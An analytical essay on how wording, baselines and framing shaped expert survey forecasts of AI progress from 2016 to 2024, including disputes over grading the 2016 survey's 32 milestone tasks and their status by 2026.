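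Suppose a bookkeeper in 2016 earns $30 an hour and checks 100 invoices an hour. By 2035, a machine can check those invoices without help. A bookkeeper in 2035 can also use the machine, then spend 12 minutes reviewing the invoices it flags as doubtful.

| Who checks 100 invoices | Errors missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper in 2016 | 5 | $30 |
| Machine alone in 2035 | 2 | $10 |
| Bookkeeper using the machine in 2035 | 1 | $10 + $6 = $16 |

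The machine meets the standard when compared with the bookkeeper of 2016, because it is both better and cheaper, but not when compared with the bookkeeper of 2035, because it is only cheaper. Improving the machine may not help. If a new model misses fewer errors, a bookkeeper who uses it may miss fewer still, perhaps one in every 200 invoices. The machine cannot outperform the worker as long as the worker's review still catches errors. If machines are compared with workers who use them, HLMI requires that people can no longer improve on a machine's work in any task, which may happen decades after machines outperform the workers of 2016.

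The list of tasks can change too. Suppose human work in 2016 consists of 100 tasks, none of which machines do better and more cheaply. By 2035 machines have taken over 60 of them, and people have found 20 new ones. Machines can now do 60% of the tasks on the 2016 list, but none of the 60 tasks that people are now paid for, which are the 40 remaining old ones and the 20 new ones. Someone who judges machines by the work that people still do would give them zero in both years. The result resembles the AI effect, although nobody has changed their mind about what counts as intelligence or demanded better performance on any task.

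A moving baseline is reasonable for some purposes. Grace and colleagues were interested in HLMI because of what would happen to society if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively than people. An employer deciding whether to hire somebody in 2035 will compare the machine with an applicant who knows how to use it, not a bookkeeper from 2016. But a forecast about future workers cannot also measure how far machines have advanced since 2016, and respondents who assumed different baselines were answering different questions.

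Adding a date to a milestone keeps its baseline from changing. One of the 32 tasks already did this by requiring the machine to prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today", meaning in 2016. That standard would still apply if journals raised their requirements after receiving large numbers of machine-proved theorems. The later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) similarly uses a 2025 baseline.

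### A dated worker and a public achievement

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 by a team that included two of the people behind the 2016 survey. The team contacted authors from the same two conferences and obtained 296 usable sets of forecasts. For most respondents, they redefined HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", reached when machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019".

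| | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | ESPAI, 2016 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Most human professions | Every task | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks |
| Human baseline | A typical human | Human workers, with no date | The median human paid to do the task in 2019 |
| Performance | At least as good | Better | Better |
| Cost | Not mentioned | Cheaper than the workers | Not mentioned |

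The date fixes the baseline, and "paid to do that task" makes clear that a robot surgeon has to beat surgeons. The team took its list of tasks from O*NET, an American database that describes what each occupation involves. The 90% threshold allows the milestone to be met even if a few difficult tasks remain.

The new definition would still be very hard to test. O*NET lists about 19,000 tasks, so proving that machines had met the milestone would take about 17,000 successful comparisons with the median worker of 2019, and many people who were working then will have retired. The threshold also gives performing an operation the same weight as filing the notes afterwards. If the remaining 10% of tasks were spread evenly across occupations, machines could reach HLMI without being able to take over any job completely. And since the definition omits cost, a machine that needs a million dollars of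 computing to write a letter would count.

The team asked people who had also answered in 2016 to use the old definition again, which was a sensible way to separate changes of opinion from changes of wording. Among the 49 whose answers the team could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people this could easily be chance. The new respondents, who used the new definition, gave a 50% date of 2060, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample analysed by the same method.

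The 2019 definition is easier to meet in almost every respect, so it should have produced an earlier date. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless take the closeness of 2058 and 2060 as a sign that opinion was stable. Researchers may instead have become more pessimistic, with the easier definition hiding the change, or they may have paid little attention to the details of either definition and answered a vaguer question about human-level AI. The two dates don't show which explanation is right.

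For the narrower milestones, the team replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public" to make it easier to judge objectively whether a forecast had come true. This should make the dates later, since a task can be feasible long before anyone does it. For 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys, the 2019 forecast still gave an earlier date than the 2016 one, so experts had probably come to expect those milestones sooner. Any later dates could be due to the new wording.

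The video game *Angry Birds* shows an advantage and a drawback of the change. Machines had not beaten the best human players when the team wrote its paper, so the milestone had clearly not been achieved, but its feasibility was open to dispute. The team suggested that no large company had tried hard enough, while the organisers of the annual *Angry Birds* competition suspected that existing methods could not yet do it. A judge would have to choose between these opinions under the 2016 wording. The 2019 wording avoids that choice, but a milestone may then remain unmet mainly because large companies have not made it a priority, even if machines could achieve it.

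Some individual tasks also changed. In 2016 a machine's song had to be "good enough to reach the US Top 40", but in 2019 it had to actually reach the chart. The new wording is easier to check because it doesn't require a judgement of quality. But a song's position also depends on marketing and on whether listeners will buy music by a machine, so it brings back adoption, which the 2016 survey had told people to ignore. The history essay moved from high school to college, which raised the standard. The LEGO task became easier because the machine could now use specialised robotic hardware, which the earlier wording had ruled out. A forecast for this task is therefore hard to interpret without the year of the survey.

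A new milestone directly addressed the moving baseline. It required a fully autonomous system to win the finals of a leading hacking contest against the best human team, provided that the team was "not making substantial use of AI tools themselves". This condition keeps the opponents from improving as AI does. But if every good team uses AI, the contest will still take place and no team will qualify as an opponent for the milestone, so it can't be tested.

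Zhang and colleagues wanted milestones that were important, easy for respondents to understand and possible to resolve in the real world, but they admitted that they could not have all three at once. HLMI is important and most people can grasp the idea, but hardly anyone could carry out the 17,000 comparisons. *Angry Birds* is easy to understand and to check, but beating its best players would change very little. Precise rules can make an important milestone easier to resolve, but they also make the question harder to understand. Gordon and Helmer faced the same difficulty in 1964 and defended their ambiguous questions by arguing that legalistic wording would put people off.

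### How far the wording moved the answers

The largest known effect of wording in these surveys is the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, which was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of FAOL within 122 years. AI Impacts repeated both questions in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 50% dates of 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL in the 2022 survey, and 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

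The gap is also in the wrong direction. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, as AI Impacts pointed out. The survey asked different people each question, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves. But it divided them at random, and two large random groups should give similar answers to questions that mean nearly the same thing.

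One difference is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". People who answered the FAOL question may have allowed for wars and other disasters. Some arithmetic shows that this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the 2023 results, the chance of FAOL reached 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI was already above 50%. If disasters alone accounted for the difference, respondents would have to believe that

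P(no disaster) ≈ 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

or less. That is at least a 60% chance, within 28 years, of a disaster severe enough to hold up automation. The same respondents were far more optimistic elsewhere in the survey, where most thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before people gave a date for FAOL, they gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of tasks in general. This could improve the FAOL answers, because a forecast about all jobs ought to consider the hardest case, or make them worse, if picturing real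 jobs leads people to think about customers and regulations that the instructions told them to ignore. The surveys do not show which happened.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking one question and combines the answers. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. His practical reason is that if a survey publishes two results, readers will choose the one they like. Of the seven articles he found that cited either forecast from that survey, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He is right about the selective quotation, but a combined date hides that a change of wording moved the answer by decades, which anyone who relies on the forecast needs to know. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable".

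Answers also changed with the framing of the question, even when the definition stayed the same. In each ESPAI survey, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to reach set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities framing), and the other half estimated the probability of reaching it within set numbers of years (the fixed-years framing). Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers under either framing.

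In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. The 2016 survey shows the effect more directly. When AI Impacts asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 40 years away, but when it asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. The same pattern appeared for most of the tasks and occupations, and again in the 2019 survey.

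A vague milestone cannot explain this difference, because both groups read the same description of it. More likely, many respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out when they saw the question. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which framing gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. The average is a fair compromise, but its precision is misleading when the two groups' forecasts are 17 years apart.

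The combined HLMI forecast fell by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, which was less than the difference between the two framings in 2023. The fall is still informative because AI Impacts used the same definition and both framings in each survey, so neither can account for the change. However, repeating the wording could not hold constant the human worker in the definition, who by October 2023 might well have been using ChatGPT.

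## Grading the 2016 tasks: where the judges disagreed

People could start checking the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 narrower tasks within a few years, whereas HLMI and FAOL may be decades away. Three attempts to grade the tasks gave different totals. Zhang and colleagues counted two as met by January 2022: Atari games and poker, where a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, counted ten by February 2023 and was 90% sure that the true number lay between 7 and 15. A few months later, Scott Alexander listed eleven in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023).

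Progress can't explain all of the difference between the first count and the second, although AI improved a great deal in that time and ChatGPT came out. Alexander dated four tasks to 2021 or earlier, but Zhang and colleagues had counted only one of them, poker. Zhang and colleagues also considered the Atari task met in 2020, yet both later lists mark it as unmet, even though machines had not become worse at Atari games.

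Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, and Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ended up disagreeing about only one task, the history essay. This makes the grading look more reliable than it was, because they had compared their judgments in the comments under Levermore's post before Alexander published. They initially disagreed about five of the 13 tasks that at least one of them was ready to count as met: transcription, translation, *StarCraft II*, the essay and explaining game moves.

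Alexander's article grades two tasks inconsistently. Its first table gives dates for transcription and for reconstructing a scene from video, while two later tables mark both as unmet. This may be a slip, but a reader using the later tables would count nine tasks as met instead of eleven.

### The words in dispute

The later surveys reused all 32 tasks, and Grace and colleagues printed the wording in an appendix to their report on those surveys. The table lists the conditions that mattered for seven disputed tasks.

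| Task | What the wording requires | Zhang and colleagues, January 2022 | Levermore, February 2023 | Alexander, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | Met | Not met | Not met |
| History essay | An essay for a high-school class that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | Not met | Not met | Met |
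| *StarCraft II* | Beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, "given a video of the screen" | Not met | Not met, after first saying met | Not met |
| Transcription | Transcribe varied accents "in a noisy environment as well as a typical human can" | Not met | Met | Met |
| Python code | Write concise, efficient, readable code for simple algorithms like quicksort, "given only" a definition of a sorted list and examples of quicksort at work | Not met | Met | Met |
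| Sorting | Learn to sort lists "much larger than in any training set used", "without being given the form of the solution" | Not met | Met | Met |
| Explaining moves | For any game a machine plays well, explain its moves in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman" | Not met | Met, after first saying not met | Met |

These graders disagreed mostly about ambiguous words. They sometimes raised the standard, apparently by accident, but none of them argued that a task had turned out not to need intelligence or that a working program wasn't really AI.

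Transcription is the clearest case. Alexander was going to mark the task as unmet because he remembered the question requiring machines to match the best human transcriptionists. Levermore pointed out that the question's wording was "a typical human", and that OpenAI's Whisper system had come close to professional transcribers in the company's own tests. Alexander then counted the task as met in his first table. Because the question set a fixed human baseline, rereading it was enough to correct the mistake. Performance in a noisy environment is harder to settle. Another commenter tried Whisper on a noisy recording with varied accents and thought it did worse than a typical person would.

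Alexander's paraphrases also raised the standard, as the abstract of the 2016 survey had. His list describes the Atari task as beating "the best human Atari players" and the laundry task as folding as well as "the best humans". The standard in the survey was professional game testers for Atari and the median clothing store employee for laundry.

The difference matters for Atari because the testers were not especially good. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, went through the wording phrase by phrase after DeepMind announced in 2020 that its Agent57 system had beaten the human baseline on 57 games. She noted that the testers had practised each game for about two hours, and that higher scores by other players were easy to find online. She had no objection to "no game-specific knowledge", though she was unsure exactly what it meant. The main problem was "all", because there are hundreds of Atari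 games. But researchers had chosen 50 of the 57 at random from a list of 123 suitable ones, so she thought success on these probably meant that the rest were feasible too.

A random sample is good evidence for "nearly all" and weaker evidence for "all". Suppose Agent57 would have lost to the testers at 5 of the 123 games. The chance that a random 50 would include none of those five is

(73 × 72 × 71 × 70 × 69) / (123 × 122 × 121 × 120 × 119) ≈ 0.07

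So a few failures among the untested games would not be very surprising. Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible. That seems right, because a laboratory would also have had a year to fix any failures. A grader who requires a public demonstration on every Atari game would still say no. The task's wording has an ordinary ambiguity, which specifying "the 57 games in the standard benchmark" would have removed.

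In *StarCraft II*, "the best human players" could mean leading professionals or the single best player in the world. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players but did not reliably beat the champions. Levermore first counted the task as met, then adopted the stricter reading after Alexander objected. A commenter replied that DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act because winning by speed alone would be boring, and that an unrestricted version could probably beat anyone. The question included no speed limit, so a grader who insists on one is adding a condition. But AlphaStar also failed the question's requirement to play from video of the screen, because it used information supplied by the game's software instead.

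The Python dispute looks most like the AI effect. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that language models should not count. They could write quicksort, but they had learned from huge amounts of public code that included quicksort, so they had been given far more than a definition and some examples. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when it does the task. The *StarCraft II* question includes the phrase "given a video of the screen", and nobody takes this to mean that the system may never have trained on anything else.

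Levermore's reading fits the question's wording better, but Stein-Perlman's may be closer to what the survey team wanted to know in 2016, which was probably whether a machine could work out an algorithm from examples. Stein-Perlman was asking which systems the question allowed, not disputing the quality of the models' code. Adding two words about training data to the question would have answered him.

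Stein-Perlman made the same objection to the sorting task but dropped it when Levermore pointed to a system that wasn't a language model. That system sorted up to a billion numbers more than three times as fast as a standard method. Stein-Perlman may have given in too easily. In that kind of system, a trained model predicts roughly where each number belongs in the list, and a sorting routine written by people does the rest. The model learns something useful for sorting, but people supply much of "the form of the solution", which the question ruled out. Levermore noted that nobody had checked his reasoning on this task.

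The graders were generous on the task of explaining game moves. Alexander had played part of a chess game in which ChatGPT explained all its moves, until it began making impossible ones. Levermore changed his verdict after ChatGPT explained its moves in Scrabble. He also asked it to imagine watching Agent57 play an Atari game, and it gave a clear account of what Agent57 was doing and why. ChatGPT had not seen Agent57 play, so it was explaining moves it had made up. The task's wording allows this because an explanation only has to feel complete to a layman, not be true. Accepting such explanations is closer to the ELIZA effect than to the AI effect. The 2019 survey had a better version, in which the explanation must help a novice improve at the game.

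The essay verdicts differ mainly because the graders had different cut-off dates and wanted different amounts of proof. Levermore found no published case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT receiving high marks. In a parallel discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader had ChatGPT answer the survey's own sample question, on whaling and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave the result 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. Another reader mentioned a philosophy professor who had called a student's ChatGPT essay the best in the class, but Levermore thought the student had probably done some of the work.

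Microsoft's Bing chatbot did persuade him, but he considered its release too late for his February cut-off. He later said that GPT-4 also seemed able to do the task. By spring 2023, he and Alexander more or less agreed about what machines could do, although their published lists still differ.

### What the verdicts do to the score

Levermore gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21. He used the median years by which respondents thought each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. He checked whether anyone had done each task by February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey, but compared the result with the forecast for 5.5 years to allow for the year in the definition of "feasible". He rounded that forecast down to the highest of the three probabilities whose median year had arrived by then, or used 10% if none had.

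For explaining game moves, the experts gave a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10, so Levermore scored them as having said 10%. The squared error is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the task was unmet and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it was met. Because the score is an average over 32 tasks, the verdict on this task changes it by 0.80 / 32 = 0.025.

Levermore's unrevised version, which is still online, has a score of 0.19. After the exchange with Alexander, he changed explaining moves to met and *StarCraft II* to unmet, and the score rose to 0.21. The *StarCraft II* change did not affect the score, because the experts had given that task a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task is met. The number of tasks met stayed at ten, so the count alone does not show the revision.

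| Verdicts | Tasks met | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 10 | 0.19 |
| Revised version | 10 | 0.21 |
| Revised version, with the essay also met | 11 | 0.24 |
| Revised version, with the essay and Atari also met | 12 | 0.26 |

If we accept Alexander's verdict on the essay and Zhang and colleagues' on Atari, the experts did slightly worse than someone who always answered 50%, whose score would be 0.25. Levermore's own uncertainty about how many tasks had been met allows larger changes. If the changed verdicts were all on tasks with a 10% forecast, the score could be as low as 0.14 with 7 tasks met or as high as 0.34 with 15.

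Some of this sensitivity comes from rounding. The experts gave the essay task a 10% chance within 2 years and a 50% chance within 7. A straight line between those points gives 38% at 5.5 years, but Levermore's method treats it as 10%. With the 38% forecast, changing the essay verdict would move the overall score by less than 0.01. Rounding accounts for much less of the sensitivity to the verdict on explaining moves, where the straight line gives only 14%.

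Levermore's comparisons are more reliable than the score itself. He calculated what the experts would have scored if they had expected everything 1.5 times later or sooner. Both did worse than the real forecasts, whether or not he counted the essay as met. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once, at random, and got a worse score, 0.31, which suggests that the experts knew something about which tasks would come first. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the experts' advantage was real but smaller than his one shuffle suggested.

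A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known in 2016 that ten of the 32 tasks, or 31%, would be met. The experts' record is still modest, and too fragile to support much confidence in their forecasts of HLMI.

### Why "feasible" favours "not yet"

A published result proves that a task is feasible, but it is almost impossible to prove that one is infeasible. Levermore therefore counted only what laboratories had done and made public, and he acknowledged that this probably made his total too low.

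The experts gave machines a 90% chance of being able to beat the best *Angry Birds* players within six years. By 2023 none had done it, and Levermore, like Zhang and colleagues, suspected this was because too little effort had gone into it. When a reader asked what laboratories could have achieved if they had tried, he considered four tasks: *Angry Birds*, laundry, learning half of the Atari games in 20 minutes, and mastering Go with no more practice than a human champion. He gave laboratories a 40–50% chance of managing two of them within a year, though he had thought about it for less than 15 minutes.

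When Zhang and colleagues made their count, they suspected that language models could already write good history essays, answer simple factual questions and read aloud convincingly. They left these tasks out because, as far as they knew, nobody had tested recent models on them. Their total of two therefore depends partly on which tasks researchers had tested.

This can make cautious forecasts look accurate. Suppose that 20 of the 32 tasks were feasible, but laboratories had attempted and published only half of those. A grader would count ten. Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about nine, so their forecasts would look about right even though they had expected less than half of what was possible. Levermore also found that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Some of the shortfall, at least in games, may reflect where companies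 chose to spend their money.

### The tasks in 2026

Of the tasks that both Levermore and Alexander marked as unmet, the status of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, has changed the most. In 2016 the median expert gave a 50% chance that machines would match the best entrants within 35 years. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's AxiomProver solved all 12 problems from the December 2025 contest, eight of them within the exam time. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* adds that it solved the other four over the following days.

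In December 2025, whether the machine had matched the best human entrants in the Putnam competition still depended on whether a time limit applied. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, the best human score was 110 out of 120. The machine's eight complete solutions were worth 80 points, so the top students were ahead when the exam ended, but the machine would have won with a few more days. The 2016 wording doesn't mention a time limit, but "perform as well as the best human entrants" could easily imply one.

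That objection is no longer persuasive. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026) reports that the companies had to submit their answers within a time limit, and that only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The Olympiad is a different contest from the Putnam, but these scores and the research results of the following autumn leave no reasonable doubt that matching the best Putnam entrants is feasible.

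The AI effect has reached contest mathematics, but only after AI systems succeeded at it. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Bradford (2026), a high-school student writing about the contest community, has heard people dismiss these results because the problems are designed to be solvable with techniques a well-prepared teenager would know. Bradford disagrees. This dispute is about what success shows, so it cannot change the grade. The 2016 question already described the Putnam as a contest "whose questions have known solutions".

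Forecasters expected proving publishable theorems to take even longer, with a 50% chance within 50 years. *How OpenAI Beat Math* (Palazzolo, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 722 papers containing AI-created solutions to problems across mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026) reports that five years earlier the company's researchers had celebrated a model that scored 55% on arithmetic problems, slightly below a group of children aged nine to 12. OpenAI has also solved a Millennium Prize problem, and any top journal in 2016 would have wanted to publish the solution.

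Machines can certainly prove theorems of the required standard, but the task also includes "generating the theorems to prove". People posed most famous open problems, and a strict grader could ask for results that the machine came up with itself. A system that can settle hundreds of open problems could very probably be made to pose some good ones within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires. The task is therefore almost certainly met, although solved problems alone do not quite prove it.

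There is no longer any serious doubt that AI can write an essay that gets good grades. The other condition, passing plagiarism detectors, has become less clear because some of the companies that sell them have added tools for spotting AI-written text. Plagiarism detectors looked for copying in 2016, so a judge who now fails an original essay because software identifies it as machine-written is applying a test that the respondents had no reason to expect.

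For text translation, AI has to match an untrained bilingual on most types of text and in most popular languages. Levermore's 2023 evidence that AI fell short was weak. Three bilingual friends thought they translated web pages better than AI did, but one of them had taken a translation course. He also noted that *Le Monde* had journalists edit its machine-assisted English edition, but those journalists are professionals, not untrained bilinguals. Another commenter found that the AI of the time was usually better than he was at translating between English and Italian, except with idioms. After three more years of progress, AI very probably meets the standard. Blind comparisons with untrained bilinguals in several languages would settle the question.

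In the running task, a two-legged robot must beat the fastest humans over five kilometres of city streets. In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in a little over 50 minutes, compared with a human record of about 57. At that pace it would cover five kilometres in about 12 minutes, while the human road record is nearly 13. Here, unusually, the feasibility clause supports counting the task as achieved, because a team whose robot can keep up this pace for 21 kilometres could surely prepare it for five. Someone could still insist on waiting for a five-kilometre race against the fastest humans.

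The laundry task is worded better than most of the others. The robot must fold "as well and as fast as" the median clothing store employee, which a grader can test with some clothes, a few employees and a stopwatch. Robotics companies have published many videos of machines folding clothes, but a video of a robot working alone doesn't show how it compares with an employee, so the task should stay open without a timed trial.

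The song task has the opposite problem, because the obvious measure, chart position, may not settle whether it has been met. In November 2025 an AI act called Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country download sales with "Walk My Walk". That chart is small, and topping it is far less of an achievement than reaching the Top 40. But the 2016 task, unlike the 2019 one, requires only that the song be good enough for the Top 40. A Top 40 hit whose complete audio came from a machine would prove that the task had been met, but the lack of one would not prove that it hadn't, so a sceptic and an enthusiast could still disagree about songs they had both heard.

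Better AI has made the least difference to the argument over the Python code task. In 2023 Stein-Perlman did not doubt that AI could write quicksort, but he objected that the models had already seen it in their training data. In July 2026 an OpenAI system won an exhibition match against the human finalists of AtCoder, one of the hardest programming contests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. Winning a harder contest does not answer Stein-Perlman's objection. To test it, someone would have to train a model on data with the sorting algorithms removed, then show it the definition and the examples.

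## Finished tasks that experts still placed in the future, 2022 and 2023

Everyone who graded the 2016 tasks in 2023 agreed that Pluribus had played poker well enough in 2019, though they disagreed about several other tasks. Yet when AI Impacts asked a new group of AI researchers about the same poker task in the summer of 2022, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine would be able to do it by 2027.

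That answer exists only because AI Impacts kept asking about poker. For the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues kept all 32 tasks from 2016, whether or not they thought a machine had already done them. Zhang and colleagues had left poker out of their 2019 survey because it had already been achieved. Leaving out finished tasks makes sense if a survey team only wants forecasts, because each respondent sees just a few tasks and a finished one takes the place of an open one. But it also means that the team decides what is finished without giving respondents a chance to disagree. Because AI Impacts kept poker, its surveys also tested whether researchers recognise a success.

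The test depends on the wording staying the same. In *FAQ*, a 2025 account of the survey's methods, Grace describes the questions as almost entirely identical from year to year, apart from new questions and a few minor edits to the task descriptions.

### What the respondents forecast

For a task that is already feasible, the right answer to "how many years?" is zero. Alexander notes that a few respondents did answer zero, so the form allowed it. He compared the median answers from 2016 and 2022 for all 32 tasks. By his dating, machines had done three of the tasks in the table before the 2022 survey. He dates the other four, which ChatGPT could do, to the year of the survey.

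| Task | Year done, by Alexander's dating | 50% year, 2016 survey | 50% year, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
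| Explain its moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than four months after the survey closed. Alexander counts five tasks that ChatGPT could do and that respondents had placed four to ten years away. The one missing from the table, placed five years away, must be either transcription or sorting lists. The best evidence for both comes from other systems, so the four in the table are clearer cases. Alexander treats "a few months" as the right answer for these tasks, but the survey asked only when a task would be feasible, so the right answer was again zero.

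Alexander found that the 2016 respondents expected six tasks too early and six too late. According to his later tables, machines had done nine of the tasks by the spring of 2023, all sooner than the 2022 respondents expected. Those respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done that early.

Forecast dates had also moved later for tasks that no machine had done. Between 2016 and 2022, 27 of the 32 medians in Alexander's table moved later and five moved earlier. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks by a different method and found nearly the same proportion, with 15 later and three earlier. But between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, forecasts for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average date moved one year earlier.

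These comparisons only work if the analyst treats both surveys in the same way. Alexander takes the 2016 answers to mean that a machine would have a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2046, while Zhang and colleagues get 2059 from the same survey. Alexander uses the median answer of the people who were asked for a year. Zhang and colleagues also include the people who were asked for a probability, fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski points out that fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement calls. The 13-year difference comes from the method alone and is much larger than most of the slips between surveys, so dates from different analyses should never be compared.

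### Five explanations and what they predict

The poker forecast may reflect the AI effect, with experts demanding more after a machine succeeded, but at least four other explanations could also account for experts placing a finished task in the future.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Respondents name a habitual distance, such as five years, whatever the year | Dates slip by as much time as has passed, for finished and unfinished tasks alike |
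| They have not heard of results outside their own subfield | Errors are worst for little-known results, and specialists do better |
| They assume that a task on the list must be undone | Finished tasks get dates in the future, but the same people do well on tasks that really are undone |
| They read the wording strictly | Errors gather on tasks with a condition that the machine arguably failed |
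| They have raised the standard | Dates slip more for tasks that machines have done than for those they haven't |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and different respondents may have had different reasons. Still, the explanations lead to predictions different enough for the survey data to be evidence for some and against others.

### A constant distance

Alexander favours the first explanation. He takes it from Platt's Law, a joke named after Charles Platt, that forecasts always put powerful AI about thirty years away. A number of years can express an attitude. "Six years" might mean, in 2016 and 2022 alike, that a problem is hard but not impossible and that the speaker supports the people working on it. If AI first does the task in 2023, someone who always answers "six years" will look prescient in a 2016 survey and foolish in a 2022 one.

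To test this, we can divide the change in the forecast date by the time between the surveys:

slip rate = (later forecast date − earlier forecast date) / (years between the surveys)

The slip rate is the number of years a predicted date moves later for each year that passes. It is 0 for an expert who sticks to one date and 1 for an expert who always says the task is the same number of years away. In Alexander's analysis, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later over six years, a rate of 0.5, and he concludes that the experts were about halfway between the two.

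The other surveys fit a constant distance much less well, including a fourth ESPAI that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the result as "sooner than we thought". *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the new 50% dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, which are still 56 years apart.

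| Forecast | Surveys compared | Change in the 50% date | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tasks (median change) | 2016 and 2022 | 3 years later | 0.5 |
| 32 tasks (average change) | 2022 and 2023 | 1 year earlier | −0.9 |
| HLMI | 2016 and 2022 | 1 year earlier | −0.2 |
| HLMI | 2022 and 2023 | 13 years earlier | −11 |
| HLMI | 2023 and 2024 | 5 years earlier | −4 |

HLMI was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and only 18 years away, in 2042, in the 2024 survey. If respondents had kept the distance constant, the date would have moved to about 2069. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) described the HLMI forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the experts had hardly changed their date. People with a settled forecast would do the same, but wording and framing affect the answers so much that it is hard to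 believe most of the experts had one.

The 2019 survey also fits the constant-distance explanation poorly. It came three years after the first survey, so the explanation implies that all the dates should have been about three years later, but most were earlier. The date for the bestselling novel moved almost 25 years earlier, and the date for the Putnam competition moved 29 years earlier.

Even the slip of three years in six hides a more interesting pattern. Grouping Alexander's 32 tasks by how far away they seemed in 2016 gives very different results:

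| Distance in the 2016 survey | Number of tasks | Median change in the date by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8.5 years | 13 | 5 years later |
| 10 years | 15 | 1 year later |
| 20 to 50 years | 4 | 19 years earlier |

Forecasts for the nearest tasks almost followed Platt's Law, staying about the same number of years away. The predicted dates for tasks ten years away mostly stayed the same, and the most distant tasks came much closer. In 2022, 16 of the 32 medians were five years away and another six were ten years away. In 2016, the most common median was ten years, for 15 tasks.

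Some of this convergence is probably chance. Each 2016 median comes from only about 22 people, because each respondent saw four tasks and only half the respondents were asked for a year. A task with an unusually early forecast from such a small group will tend to get a more ordinary one from the next group. But chance doesn't explain the clusters of forecasts at five and ten years. Respondents seem to have chosen a round number to mean "fairly soon" or "not soon". They did respond to progress, since the typical number fell from ten to five, but they seem to have made little distinction between tasks. Forecasts can't give much information about order if half of them are the same, which would also account for the very weak correlation (between 0.1 and 0.2) that Alexander found between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected machines to do the tasks and the order in which machines did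 them.

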